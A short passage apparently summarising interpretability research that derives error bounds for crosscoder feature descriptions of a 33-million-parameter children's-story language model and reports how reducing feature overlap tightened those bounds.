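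The experiments used a language model with 33 million parameters that writes simple children's stories, about 4,000 times larger than the transformers that find the largest number. The method produced meaningful bounds for individual layers of one kind but not for the whole model, and it isn't yet practical for large models. Much of the error arises when several features affect the same unit. The researchers therefore trained crosscoders to avoid such overlaps, much as certified training favours networks with tight bounds. The strongest feature's average share of the input to a unit rose from 30 to 60 per cent with almost no loss of accuracy in the description. Separating the features further made the description less accurate.
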